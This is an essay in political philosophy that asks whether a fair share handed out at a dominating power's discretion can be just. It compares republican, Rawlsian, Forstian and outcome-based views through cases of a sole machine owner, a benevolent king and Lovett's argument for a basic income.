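# Can a fair distribution be just if a dominating power grants it at its own discretion?

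## The question and the terms it needs

Political philosophers ask how people divide a society's wealth and who has the power to change the division. Theories of distributive justice deal mostly with the first question. Republicanism, which here means a philosophical tradition and not a party's politics, deals with the second. Its central objection is to having to live at someone else's mercy. The tradition began in ancient Rome and revived in the Italian cities of the Renaissance and in seventeenth-century England. Its best-known living exponents include Philip Pettit of Princeton University and Frank Lovett. The two concerns often lead to the same judgment, because people with unchecked power over others often use it to take more than their share. They lead to different judgments when a ruler whom nobody can check gives everyone a fair and generous share. Whether that society is just depends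 on what justice is about, and philosophers disagree on that.

### The sole owner and three comparisons

Suppose that one woman owns the machines that produce nearly everything in a community of 1,000 residents. Every year she pays each resident 50,000, which is enough for a comfortable life, and she lives on the same amount herself. No law obliges her to pay, and no court or assembly can order her to. A strike would not hurt her, since the machines need nobody's labour. She could halve the payment tomorrow, attach conditions to it, or stop it, but suppose that she never does.

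Her payment is a discretionary grant, a benefit that the giver may change or stop at will and that the recipient cannot claim by right. A secured share is a benefit that the recipient can enforce and whose terms the giver cannot change alone. Both conditions are necessary. If the residents could sue for the sum the owner had announced, but she could announce a new sum each January, they could enforce only the amount she chose.

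Three other arrangements serve as comparisons. In all of them the owner keeps her machines, but a charter fixes the payments, a court outside her control enforces the charter, and only a vote in which all residents have equal say can amend it. Under the equal secured share, each resident gets the same 50,000 as before. Under the smaller secured share, each resident gets 30,000 because the machines produce less under the charter, perhaps because the courts and votes slow production. Under the unequal secured shares, the total stays at 50 million a year, but the 500 residents born in the northern district get 60,000 each and the 500 born in the southern district get 40,000 each.

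| Arrangement | Yearly payment to each resident | Can the residents enforce it? | What differs from the owner's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's discretionary grant | 50,000 | No | |
| Equal secured share | 50,000 | Yes | Control |
| Smaller secured share | 30,000 | Yes | Control and amount |
| Unequal secured shares | 60,000 or 40,000, by district of birth | Yes | Control and equality |

The equal secured share is the cleanest test. Residents receive the same payments every year as they did under the grant, and only the power behind the payments has changed. But a resident who worries that the money will stop has a worse life than one who doesn't, so the two societies may also differ in how well people's lives go. To remove that difference, suppose that the residents under the grant trust the owner completely and plan their lives as if the payments were certain. Anyone who still thinks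 the secured society is more just must then think that power over people matters to justice in itself. An outcome view, which judges justice by who ends up with what, regardless of who decided it, has to rate the two societies as equally just, unless it counts power among the things people end up with.

When the secured share is also smaller, the comparison shows how much income a person would give up to be rid of the owner's power, here 20,000 a year, or two-fifths of a resident's income. It cannot show whether that power is an injustice, because the size of the share and its security both change. A person could call the owner's society unjust and still prefer to live in it rather than give up that much, and the same person might well switch if the charter paid 49,000.

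With its unequal secured shares, the two-district charter gives the residents control without equality, the reverse of the owner's grant. Someone who condemns both arrangements must think that justice requires both equality and control. The two-district charter gives the residents the same control as the equal secured share, so a reader comparing those two has only the inequality to judge. The southerners' 40,000 under the two-district charter is more than anybody receives under the smaller secured share, so a person who cares mainly about how the poorest fare has a reason to prefer the two-district charter, even though it is less equal.

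### Domination and the kindly master

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit traces the complaint to the Romans, who used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master. Modern republicans usually explain it with the example of a kind master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the law lets a man treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, even whip them, but he means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, his slaves would be free if he were kinder still and never interfered with them. It would also follow that a slave who stays on his master's good side by reading his moods becomes freer as he gets better at it. Republicans find both conclusions hard to believe, because the slave still has a master, even if his life is better than it would be under a cruel one. Frederick Douglass,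 who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

You are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in your choices and you do not share in controlling that power. Non-domination, the republican idea of freedom, means that nobody has such power over you.

The kindly master dominates without interfering, but someone can also interfere without dominating. In an example of Pettit's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. When she pleads and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her. Republicans say much the same about a tax or a speed limit in a state whose citizens share equally in controlling it.

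Interference needs a definition, because it is not obvious that a person who stops giving has interfered with anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Pettit counts removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another, and misrepresenting it as interference. A passer-by who gives a beggar a coin on Monday and nothing on Tuesday hardly seems to do any of these. The sole owner, however, controls nearly everything the residents could live on. If she stopped paying, they would lose most of the options they now have. If she paid only those who kept quiet about her, she would replace the option of speaking and eating with the option of speaking and going without. Someone who insists that withholding a gift is never interference will disagree, but that view is easier to maintain about a small gift than about a whole livelihood.

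Discretion alone does not make power dominating. Republican theorists need not object to the discretion that the United States Congress has delegated to the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, so long as the bank stays answerable for the goals it serves and the means it uses. But they disagree about what kind of control is needed. Lovett requires only that rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain the power. Pettit, whose view the definition of domination above follows, requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. The owner's power is dominating on both views, because there are neither rules nor votes to control it. If she handed the machines to a board bound by strict published rules that the residents had no part in writing and could not amend, the board's power would still be dominating on Pettit's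 view but might not be on Lovett's.

On either test, the control must come from something other than the good intentions of the person in power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett denies that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination. Pettit requires an external check that either removes the option of interfering or keeps the powerful from seriously considering it. So if the owner solemnly vowed to go on paying, the residents would be as dominated as before, unless a court could hold her to the vow.

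Domination is also different from poverty. A farmer whose crop fails for lack of rain may be far poorer than any of the owner's residents, but is dominated only figuratively, because no one decides whether it rains. The residents are comfortable, but they have a master. They closely fit Pettit's description of domination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), because their welfare depends on someone else's decision and they have no recourse against it. Pettit recalls an eighteenth-century writer's argument about Britain's lightly taxed American colonies, that a government with the power to take one penny has the power to take the last. The argument also applies to the owner's payments, since an owner who can withhold one at will can withhold all of them.

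The definition of domination must leave out injustice. Many theorists treat injustice as part of what domination is, and in ordinary speech the word is a reproach. But if "domination" meant unjust power, saying that the owner dominates the residents would already be saying that she wrongs them, without giving a reason to anyone who doubted it. The definition used here describes only who is able to do what to whom, and under whose control. Everyone can then agree that the owner dominates the residents and still disagree about whether her society is just.

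### Four judgements that are easy to confuse

Someone who praises the owner's arrangement may be praising any of several things. The simplest is that it is good for people, in the sense that their lives go well. The residents' lives do go well on 50,000 a year. Republicans can accept this, just as they accept that slaves with a kind master are better off than slaves with a cruel one.

Whether the distribution is fair depends on how much each person has compared with the others. By the simplest standard, strict equality of material goods, the owner's grant is fair every year that she pays it. But a distribution can be fair without being good for people. If everybody had 3,000, the shares would be just as equal and the residents would be miserable. The most common criticism of strict equality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, is that everyone could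 be materially better off if incomes were allowed to differ.

Legitimacy is a ruler's or institution's right to decide and enforce, which is a separate matter from whether its decisions are good. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit describes the problem as how to justify morally the way a state exercises its monopoly of power over its more or less permanent adult residents. He sorts the proposed justifications by whether they appeal to benefits, merit or will, and he thinks republicans should prefer the last kind, which requires that the state's will should not dominate. The sole owner is not a state, but her power over what the residents live on raises the same problem. A defender who points to what she pays them is appealing to benefits. That may be a good justification, but it does not show that the residents have any control over her.

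The remaining judgement is that the society is just, and the dispute over it is partly about what it covers. Pettit allows that a legitimate state may fail to establish a fully just order, and that an illegitimate state may establish one that is just in broad outline. He adds that one could express both concerns, with legitimacy and with a just order, as concerns with justice. So two people can agree that the residents live well, that their shares are fair and that the owner has no right to rule them, yet disagree about whether the society is just, because one is considering only what the residents receive and the other is also considering how they stand towards the person they receive it from.

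Under the two-district charter, every resident lives decently, but the division looks unfair because it depends on where people were born. The residents made the rule and can amend it on equal terms, which gives it at least a strong claim to legitimacy. Anyone who calls this society unjust is giving fairness more weight than legitimacy, while anyone who calls the owner's society unjust is doing the reverse.

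### Three families of answer

Republicans hold that a just society is one whose members enjoy non-domination. Pettit argues that justice must be robust, meaning that it must hold now and would still hold if the will or virtue of others changed. On this view, the owner's grant cannot make her society just, no matter how equal or large the grant is.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls put equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle, which requires economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. A Rawlsian therefore has to ask what liberties the owner's residents have before asking how much she pays them, and a larger payment cannot make up for a missing liberty.

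Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. The owner's equal grant passes this test and the two-district charter fails it, since nobody chooses where to be born.

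## A benevolent despot who gives everyone a fair share

A state can free its people from one another's power while keeping them all under its own, as a good despot might.

Suppose a king with absolute power governs a country well. His laws stop landlords from evicting tenants on a whim and employers from sacking workers who answer back, and every adult gets the same comfortable income. Courts enforce these rules between subjects but never against the king, who can change any law by decree. In thirty years, all his changes have been improvements. The sole owner of the machines only paid people, but the king also protects them from each other. This protection is a good part of what republicans want from a state, so he is a harder case for them.

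### What republican justice asks of a state

Pettit (2012) argues in *On the People's Terms* that people are free to the extent that public protections secure them all in the same fundamental choices. In *Republican Justice*, Nicholas Southwood (2015) sets out the theory of justice that Pettit builds on this idea. In this theory, justice concerns only relations between citizens, such as employer and employee or husband and wife. Relations between citizens and the state are a matter of legitimacy. Justice requires only non-domination, and other values matter to it only so far as they help people escape one another's power.

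Nobody could be free from domination in every choice, so Pettit has to say which choices matter and how much protection is enough. He settles both questions with his "eyeball test". People pass it when they can meet anyone's gaze as an equal and have no need to grovel or flatter.

Pettit would protect the choices that people must control to hold their heads up, such as what to believe and say, whom to associate with and what work to do. He leaves out lavish spending, using any land one likes and attacking people for fun. His formal rule is that everyone must be able to exercise a protected freedom at the same time, and each person must be able to exercise it together with all her other protected freedoms. Speaking one's mind meets this rule, but using any land one likes does not, because two people may want the same field.

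The protection also has to be public. A tenant has it if the law stops her landlord from throwing her out and everybody involved knows that it does, but not if her landlord just happens to be timid.

Pettit wants everyone to have equal status as a free person, but unlike many egalitarians, he thinks that enough resources will give people that status, even if their resources are unequal. A state that kept everybody equally miserable would fail his standard, since its people could not pass the eyeball test. Once everyone has enough, some may be a good deal richer than others. In money, at least, the king gives his subjects more than Pettit's standard demands.

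Southwood thinks the standard permits too much. He imagines one citizen who is pretty rich because his grandparents were very rich, and another who is barely above the threshold because hers were paupers. Neither did anything to deserve the difference. It looks unfair, and to that extent unjust, even if neither dominates the other. Pettit responds to this kind of worry by arguing that empirical effects would keep such gaps from growing very large under a republican state. He also complains that theories demanding more fairness often read like manuals for how God ought to have arranged things. Southwood replies that a gap can be unfair without being enormous, and that a somewhat higher inheritance tax would narrow this one. He seems right about that, since states routinely adjust inheritance taxes.

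In the kingdom, the worker can look her employer in the eye and the tenant can do the same with his landlord, so both relations pass the eyeball test. Neither of them can look the king in the eye, but he is not a fellow citizen, and his relation to them is a matter of legitimacy rather than justice. Southwood points out in a note that Pettit treats the two standards as independent, so a state could be just and still thoroughly illegitimate, as in a benign despotism. On Pettit's 2012 theory, then, the king's country may well be just, although he has no right to rule it.

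It is odd for a republican to stop there. If an employer dines with the king, his workers are safe from him only until the king decides to do his friend a favour. Workers who know this would be wise to flatter the employer. The king's power over the law therefore affects the relations that his laws were meant to put right.

Southwood also questions what the eyeball test measures, since people who all suffer a similar amount of domination, some at work and others at home, might be able to look one another in the eye as fellow subordinates. The king's subjects could pass the test with each other partly because they are all equally subordinate to him.

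### The robustness argument

In *Justice: Social and Political* (2015), Pettit takes a stricter view and treats both concerns as matters of justice. Social justice is about what people receive under their institutions, and political justice is about their share in controlling those institutions. His argument for needing both starts from the difference between satisfying a person's claim and giving that person justice.

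Suppose an employer owes a worker a month's wages. He pays her, but only because he is in a good mood and has the cash, and he would have kept the money if he had wanted a new car that week. By Pettit's distinction, he has satisfied her claim but has not given her justice, because justice would have required him to pay whether he felt like it or not.

A society cannot rely on every employer's character, so justice as a public matter depends on institutions. People's claims must hold whether or not those who owe them something are inclined to honor them. Law can secure this, because a worker who can go to court gets her wages even in weeks when her employer would rather not pay.

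Pettit then applies the same reasoning to whoever makes the law. If the king can repeal the wage law tomorrow, the worker depends on his will instead of her employer's. So public justice must also hold whatever the law-makers want. A despot may therefore treat his subjects justly without their enjoying justice.

Pettit's historical example is the Jewish citizens of Germany before the anti-Semitic measures. The law may have treated them justly as long as it gave them what it gave other citizens. But on this argument they did not enjoy justice, because that treatment depended on the will of people who could change the law.

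The example is persuasive partly because readers know what came next, and it is hard to say how strongly they would react if no measures had ever followed. Its force also depends on the year. Under the Weimar constitution, Jewish Germans had the same vote as everyone else. If they already lacked justice in 1928, then an equal vote had not secured it, and a minority needs protections that a majority cannot remove. The spring of 1933 fits the argument better. In March the Enabling Act let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, and about two weeks later a new law began to force Jews out of the civil service. Their legal position had already gone badly wrong in the time between the two laws.

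The employer fails because he pays on a whim, but a just king keeps the wage law even on his bad days because he believes that he owes it to his subjects. By the standard that the employer fails, the king gives them justice. But he cannot ensure that they would still be treated this way if he stopped being just, or if he died and a worse son took the throne. The conclusion about despots therefore depends on the demand that Pettit makes of law-makers, and someone could accept the everyday thought about moods and debts without accepting that demand.

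### Justice or its security?

A person who goes no further will instead say that the subjects have justice, but have it insecurely. Many good things can be had insecurely. If a family's boiler is failing, their house may be cold next week, but that risk doesn't make it any less warm tonight.

Pettit's (2024) discussion of respect in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism* offers an outline of an answer. People who respect one another rule out certain kinds of treatment across a large range of possible situations, not just when it suits them. If a man refrains from humiliating his wife only because he is cheerful today, he doesn't respect her, even today. Whether he respects her depends partly on what he would do in other moods, whereas tonight's warmth doesn't depend on what the boiler would do next week. If justice is like respect in this way, the subjects' fair but insecure shares don't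 amount to justice.

Ordinary speech gives some support to each side. People say that a judge did justice in a particular case, and this can be true even if a tyrant could have dismissed the judge that morning. They also say that there is no justice in a country where the police leave you alone only because the minister likes you. The first remark is about an act, and the second is about the condition in which people live. Pettit's claim is about that condition. Understood this way, it is plausible but more modest than it sounds, because a defender of an outcome view can agree that the king's subjects live under someone who could take their shares away, and still deny that the shares themselves are unjust.

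It is also unclear how much robustness justice requires. Voters can repeal a wage law as surely as a king can, so if justice had to survive every possible change of will among the law-makers, no society would have had it. Critics also doubt that any power is ever fully under control. Pettit holds that the only way to guard people against the law-maker is to let them share equally in controlling it, since otherwise those with less control would be at the mercy of those with more. But a shared vote does not protect a law from changes of will. A worker whose fellow citizens outvote her has still lost the wage law because other people changed their minds, although, unlike the king's subject, she had a part in the decision.

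If all that mattered were that people's shares be robust, meaning secure whatever anyone came to want, the best arrangement would be a law that nobody could change, and an equal vote would be a poor substitute. Republicans do not usually draw that conclusion. So either robustness is a proxy for something else, such as having a say, or robustness and having a say are separate requirements.

### Forst's question of who decides

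Rainer Forst, a political philosopher in Frankfurt, holds that having a say is central to justice. "Two Pictures of Justice", the lead essay in his 2014 volume *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, contrasts two ways of thinking about justice. The first focuses on goods. It interprets the old formula "to each his own" as a question about what each person should get, either compared with others or measured against some idea of enough. The second, which Forst defends, focuses on relations between people, above all on who has power over whom and whether they can justify it.

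Forst notices that philosophers arguing about equality often use the example of a mother dividing a cake. Egalitarians want equal slices unless there is a special reason for unequal ones, and their critics want everyone to have enough. Neither side asks how the cake was made or, more importantly for Forst, who gets to act as the mother and divide it.

Forst thinks it essential that there be no great machine for distributing goods, even one with the right programme, which someone attached to the picture centred on goods might imagine is all that is needed. Such a machine would turn people into passive recipients of goods, and they would not thereby receive justice. He makes the same point about a great Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state, that hands out manna people can use for whatever they need. This might be good compared with dire need, but it would have little to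 do with political and social justice. Forst also considers a dictatorship that largely secures people's basic capabilities, meaning their real ability to live a decent life. He grants that it would in some respects be better than a democracy whose people were destitute, but denies that it would be more just.

These verdicts rest on what Forst calls the right to justification. Anyone who lives under a set of political and social rules may demand reasons for them. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege he denies to others or simply assumes that they share his outlook, and general, so that they include everyone affected. People must also have working procedures through which they can demand the reasons and challenge the answers; it is not enough that they would have agreed if asked. The king therefore fails even if all his laws are wise and his subjects might well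 have accepted every one of them, because he never had to ask.

Forst also has a reason to be suspicious of the king's generosity. He quotes Kant on rich men who take pride in helping the poor. Kant thought much of their wealth came from the injustice of governments that favoured some people over others, and he wondered whether their help counted as beneficence. The king's subjects can similarly ask how he came to own everything in the country. If they produced it and he took it by decree, his yearly payment seems to be a partial return of what he took rather than a gift.

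Forst claims only that the dictatorship is not more just than the destitute democracy. He does not claim that the democracy is just, and by his own standard it may well not be. He distinguishes fundamental justice, under which everyone has an effective power to demand and challenge justifications, from full justice, under which people have used that power to set up justified institutions. Even fundamental justice requires rights, information and material means. Citizens who spend the day looking for food are in no position to question a minister, so severe destitution can undermine the power to demand justifications that Forst values in a democracy.

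A comparison between two despots is a harder case for Forst. Suppose the king's brother rules the neighbouring country with the same powers but lets his people go hungry while his barns are full. Most people would say that the brother treats his subjects more unjustly. Forst can probably agree, because letting them go hungry is a further act that the brother could not justify to them. But if the king's generosity makes his rule less unjust than his brother's, then what people receive affects how just their society is. It is then hard to see why a dictatorship that feeds everyone could never be more just than a democracy that does not.

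Forst's answer has to depend on why the democracy is destitute. He argues that people deprived by a natural catastrophe should get help out of moral solidarity, while people deprived by exploitation should get it as a matter of justice. If drought has emptied the democracy's barns, its hunger is a misfortune and does not count against its justice in the way that the brother's full barns count against him.

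### Where Forst and Pettit part

Both philosophers condemn the king's rule, and Pettit thinks their views differ little. Forst suggested that republicans of Pettit's kind treat people as passive, as if institutions only had to shelter them. Pettit answers that the eyeball test is for the weaker party to apply. If the worker judges that she has good reason to fear her employer, her judgement, and presumably her testimony, is a call for change.

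Forst and Pettit also use the word "arbitrary" differently. For Forst, rule is arbitrary, and therefore a form of domination, when people are subject to it without adequate justification. For Pettit, a power to interfere is arbitrary when it depends on the will of whoever holds it, and people who disagree about values may still be able to agree on whether it does. Pettit suspects that the two theories may differ only in terminology, since Forst also thinks that a power dependent on its holder's will is unjustifiable because it puts the interferer in charge. Both definitions lead to the same verdict on the kingdom, although calling the rule arbitrary in Forst's sense already means judging it unjustified.

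The two theories can disagree about cases other than the kingdom. Under the two-district charter, northerners get 20,000 a year more than southerners, though the southerners still live decently. It is hard to find anything in the charter that Pettit's theory would condemn, because everyone shares in control and no one has to flatter anyone else. Forst can ask what reason the northerners have for the extra 20,000, since they would not accept "We were born here" as a reason from the south. The southerners cannot vote the difference away, because there are 500 of them and 500 northerners. It is less certain that Forst would condemn the charter. As Pettit quotes him, the worst-off have a qualified veto where an arrangement violates their basic standing as equals, and the southerners would have to show that a gap in income does that.

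Pettit and Forst also disagree about whether anything could outweigh the claim to respect. Pettit is a consequentialist, so he judges actions and institutions by whether they best serve the good overall, and he counts mutual respect among the most important goods. Forst prefers to speak of a categorical right and finds it hard to imagine a value that could outweigh it. Pettit replies that a right might have to give way too, for instance if killing one person were the only way to save millions. A consequentialist could therefore defend the king's rule during an emergency that only the king could handle, while accepting that his subjects were not free.

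Pettit ends by asking whether a democracy chooses certain arrangements because they will let people look one another in the eye, or whether the arrangements let people do so because a democracy chose them. He thinks neither he nor Forst has clearly addressed this question. He firmly gives the first answer and suspects that Forst is drawn to the second.

Suppose the distribution machine pays everyone a fair share, its builder is dead, and no living person can alter it. Domination requires somebody who holds the power, and here nobody does. Pettit therefore has less reason to object to the machine than to the king, though he might still object to life under a dead man's rules or to whatever the machine does not cover. Forst's objection is as strong as before, because the recipients still have no part in deciding what they get or why. If the machine seems as bad as the king, then the trouble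 with the king is not only that he might change his mind.

### Judging a procedure by its results

The most direct challenge to Forst comes from people who think he focuses on the wrong thing. One of them is the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judges a society by whether its members can do and be what a life of dignity requires. In a passage from *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Forst quotes, she argues that theories centred on procedures get their priorities backwards. Justice, she says, is surely about the quality of people's lives, and we will end up rejecting any procedure, however elegant, whose results offend our sense of dignity and fairness. She compares the defender of procedures to a cook with a fancy pasta-maker who tells her guests the pasta must be good because the machine is the best on the market.

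Forst replies that the comparison with a pasta-maker reveals the mistake. A pasta-maker exists to make pasta, but a political order consists of the people who live under it, so how it treats them while reaching a result is part of what we are judging. He concludes that a result is just only if it comes about under conditions that everyone can accept, which means without some people ruling arbitrarily over others.

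That is a good answer to anyone who would be content with the king, but it does not answer Nussbaum's point. Even if a distribution can be just only when people reach it in the right way, they may still reach a bad one in the right way, and then we need some means of recognising that it is bad. Forst's test is whether the losers could reject the reasons offered. But a southerner who rejects the reasons for the two-district charter will probably say that it is unfair to pay people according to where they were born, which is a judgement about who gets what.

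Simon Caney, a political theorist at Oxford, builds on this kind of point in his response to Forst in the same volume. He thinks that justice includes both an account of how to distribute benefits and burdens and an account of who may exercise power and how, and that neither is more basic. He calls this the Two Picture View. Someone might believe that justice requires economic equality and also that an elected government may legitimately pursue some other policy. That person could consistently think the government's policy unjust and its authority legitimate.

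Much of Forst's case against the goods-centred picture concerns what it leaves out, and Caney replies that the better theories of distribution leave out less than Forst supposes. Luck egalitarians, for example, care how a distribution came about, because they distinguish poverty caused by bad luck from poverty caused by a gamble the person chose to take. Rawls counts the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society must provide, which has consequences for how firms treat their workers. Caney adds that even if a theory of distribution does leave out power, the remedy is to add an account of power to it, rather than to make distribution a subordinate matter.

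Forst also holds that claims to goods do not simply exist and that people can establish them only by debating them in suitable procedures. Caney thinks that this treats two kinds of justification as one. A government may well have to justify a principle to people through some political process before imposing it on them. But a sound philosophical argument could show that the principle is correct without anyone having voted on it. Pettit seems closer to Caney than to Forst on this point, because he believes that there is a standard for democracy to aim at.

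Caney's other objection concerns hunger that nobody caused. Forst thinks solidarity is the reason to help a farmer whose crop failed for lack of rain, but Caney sees no reason to deny that people owe the farmer this help as a matter of justice. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports Caney's view, as do philosophers such as Henry Shue and Amartya Sen. Caney also borrows a rule from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that a definition may tidy the unclear edges of common usage but not exclude any large part of it, and he thinks Forst's definition of justice breaks this rule. If Caney is right, drought does not excuse the hunger in the destitute democracy, at least if the democracy or its richer neighbours could relieve it, and Forst loses his best explanation of why the dictatorship that feeds people is no more just than the democracy.

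Forst can defend the priority of power by saying that whoever has the authority to distribute settles everything else. He calls the principle that assigns this authority the most important principle of distribution. This is a sensible warning about politics, because people who have no say over the rules tend to lose out under them, and the king's subjects have been lucky for thirty years. But a question can come first in practice without its answer settling the others. A family may need to decide who cuts the cake before anyone can eat, and the person they choose can still cut it unfairly.

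Caney's view allows us to say that the king distributes justly but has no right to rule. This fits the comparison with his brother, who neither distributes justly nor has a right to rule, and it lets someone admire the king's payments without excusing his power. But it gives no single answer to whether the country is just. Forst does give one, as does Pettit in 2015, but both have to convince people who find nothing wrong with their shares that they have not yet received justice.

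## A basic income paid by the sole owner

Frank Lovett thinks that republicans can work out what people should receive without first deciding what a fair share is. In *Domination and Distributive Justice* (2009), he argues that anyone who wants to minimise domination has to support some form of unconditional basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual, rich or poor, working or not. The sole owner's 50,000 has fitted that description every year so far, but the argument requires more than money, so the payment alone does not make her community a model republic.

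### What makes a payer a master

The argument draws on Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), which holds that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Domination therefore requires dependence, an imbalance of power and arbitrariness, and the owner's grant involves all three.

People depend on a relationship to the extent that they think they would lose a lot by leaving it. In *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Simon Cotton gives the example of a rich employee who may spend all day soothing her boss but does not depend on him, because she could easily do without the job. The owner's residents do depend on her, because they have no other livelihood. If a town down the road paid newcomers 49,000, leaving would cost a resident only 1,000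 a year plus moving expenses, and the residents would depend on her much less.

The imbalance is just as plain, because the residents have no power over the owner. Some philosophers doubt that domination requires an imbalance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andreas Schmidt's example of two evenly matched gunslingers, who seem to dominate each other because either could shoot first. That dispute doesn't affect this case, since the imbalance is present. The owner's power is also arbitrary, because nothing constrains what she pays.

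Domination also requires a social relationship, a condition the sole owner might not meet. Lovett says that two people are in a social relationship only if the best thing for one to do depends on what the other does or is likely to do. Someone buying a newspaper at a busy station is not in one with the seller, because neither charm nor rudeness will change the price. Cotton objects that this condition wrongly excludes some very powerful people. He imagines a factory that dumps waste on a poor farmer's land, and whose owner would ignore any plea, threat or payment the farmer could manage. Since nothing the farmer does affects what the factory does, Cotton concludes that Lovett cannot call this domination.

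The sole owner might be just as indifferent. Suppose she pays no matter what the residents do, and would stop only for reasons that had nothing to do with them. They would gain nothing by flattering her, but they would still have to decide every spring whether to plant potatoes, and the sensible choice would depend on whether she was going to pay. This dependence seems to be enough for a social relationship, unless her decisions must also depend on theirs, as Cotton's stricter wording requires. An owner whom nobody can influence now might also start to care later what people say about her, and republicans insist that such possibilities count.

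### From dependence to a basic income

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) quotes the principle in Lovett's book that a society is just to the extent that its basic structure (its main institutions) minimises the expected sum of domination among its present and future members, counting each member's domination equally. The principle refers to the expected sum because nobody can know exactly how institutions will work out.

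The argument for a basic income starts from needs. Everyone needs food and shelter, so people who cannot provide these for themselves depend on whoever will. In a passage that Cotton quotes, Lovett argues that a provider who can arbitrarily withhold such necessities dominates the people who depend on them, even while supplying them. Lovett is writing about charity, but his argument also applies to the owner's grant, which is charity on a very large scale. Taylor quotes the same passage in *Donation without Domination* as an example of republicans' unfavourable attitude to private giving.

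Republicans want to reduce domination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this means curbing either the master's arbitrary power or his subjects' dependence on him. A basic income reduces the dependence. An apprentice baker with no other income has to put up with an employer who changes her hours whenever he likes. With a basic income, she can quit and still buy food, and because her employer knows this, he has a reason to treat her better even if she never leaves. A basic income also lets a wife leave a husband who controls the household accounts, provided that the payment goes to her and not to the household.

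Republicans want the payment to be unconditional because somebody has to judge whether conditions are met. If the apprentice can get help only by looking for work, an official has to decide whether she has looked hard enough. If people who quit get less than people who are sacked, he also has to decide whether she quit or was sacked. She may then have escaped the baker only to depend on the official. Drugge (2025), in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?*, points out that the law binds such officials but also leaves them discretion, and that oversight does not always work well. A worker thinking of resigning also has to consider that she might not qualify for conditional benefits, whereas she would already be receiving a basic income. Drugge notes that Lovett would ideally put the basic income in the constitution, where a temporary majority could not easily take it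 away.

Lovett, quoted by BIEN, calls the best level of the grant "a more difficult problem than one might expect". His principle implies that the grant should rise for as long as raising it reduces the expected total of domination. It would have to cover basic needs, because people become dependent on others to meet them, but that may not be enough. Lazar (2020), in *Work, Domination, and the False Hope of Universal Basic Income*, argues that a grant meant to minimise domination at work has to be higher than one meant for other purposes, because workers must be able to credibly threaten to leave.

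Drugge adds that people judge a loss of income by what they had before, as well as by whether they can still afford food. Suppose the apprentice earns 40,000 from the baker on top of the owner's 50,000. If she quits, she keeps about 56 per cent of her income, but her rent stays the same. In 2022, unemployment insurance replaced more than that for a single, childless worker on two-thirds of the mean wage. It replaced 78 per cent of net income in Denmark and an average of 65 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. So even with 50,000 a year from the owner, she might put up with a lot from the baker to keep her job.

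Drugge concludes that replacing unemployment insurance with a basic income would make many insured workers more vulnerable to their employers, but would help people whom insurance serves badly, such as part-time and gig workers. Anyone who wants to minimise total vulnerability would have to weigh the first group's losses against the second group's gains.

### The same money from a different payer

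The owner's grant does much of what Lovett wants a basic income to do, since it lets the apprentice leave the baker and the wife leave her husband. But they can leave only because the owner pays them, and nobody can leave the owner.

Suppose that before the machines came, the residents earned their living in one another's shops, and 400 of the 1,000 were dominated by an employer or a spouse. If each of those 400 had a domination score of 5 points, the total was 2,000. A large enough grant brings their scores down to 0 but puts all 1,000 residents under the owner's power. If that power counts for 1 point per resident, the new total is 1,000, and by Lovett's principle she has made the community more just. If it counts for more than 2 points per resident, she has made the community less just.

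It is hard to believe that the owner's power counts for so little, since she can take away everything the residents live on, while the baker could take away only the apprentice's wages. If her power counts for 10 points per resident, the total has risen from 2,000 to 10,000, and on Lovett's view the owner's kindness does not reduce it.

Under the charter that pays everyone an equal secured share, the same 50,000 frees the apprentice from the baker, and no one has the discretion over it that the owner had, so the total should be close to 0. Who pays therefore matters as much as how much they pay, and a community could well do better by Lovett's principle with a smaller payment from a payer it controls.

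Lovett treats a basic income as only one part of freedom from domination. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where he teaches, his 2022 book *The Well-Ordered Republic* holds that this freedom consists in institutions that include democracy, the rule of law and a publicly provided basic income. MacGilvray (2023), in a review of the book, reports that it also requires public officials to be meaningfully accountable to the people they rule. The sole owner pays the income but is not accountable in this way.

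### Adding up domination

A principle that minimises total domination can leave one person heavily dominated. Suppose that a landlord has ten tenants and the town has one housing inspector. If the inspector visits all ten, he can see each only occasionally, and the landlord keeps some petty powers over them, such as walking in without notice. We can score this as 1 point of domination per tenant, or 10 in total. One tenant lives at the top of a long mountain track. If the inspector never visits her, he has time to protect the other nine completely, but she is at the landlord's mercy. She then scores 8 points and the others 0. Because the total falls from 10 to 8, Lovett's principle implies that the inspector should not visit her. The principle counts everyone equally in the sense that a point of domination weighs the same whoever suffers it, but it still leaves her unprotected.

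Lovett could answer that being wholly at someone's mercy is far more than eight times as bad as having a nosy landlord. If the tenant on the mountain scores 20, the inspector should visit everybody. But if the landlord has thirty tenants, visiting them all leaves a total of 30, and abandoning her is again the better choice. However heavily we score her domination, enough small gains for other people will outweigh it.

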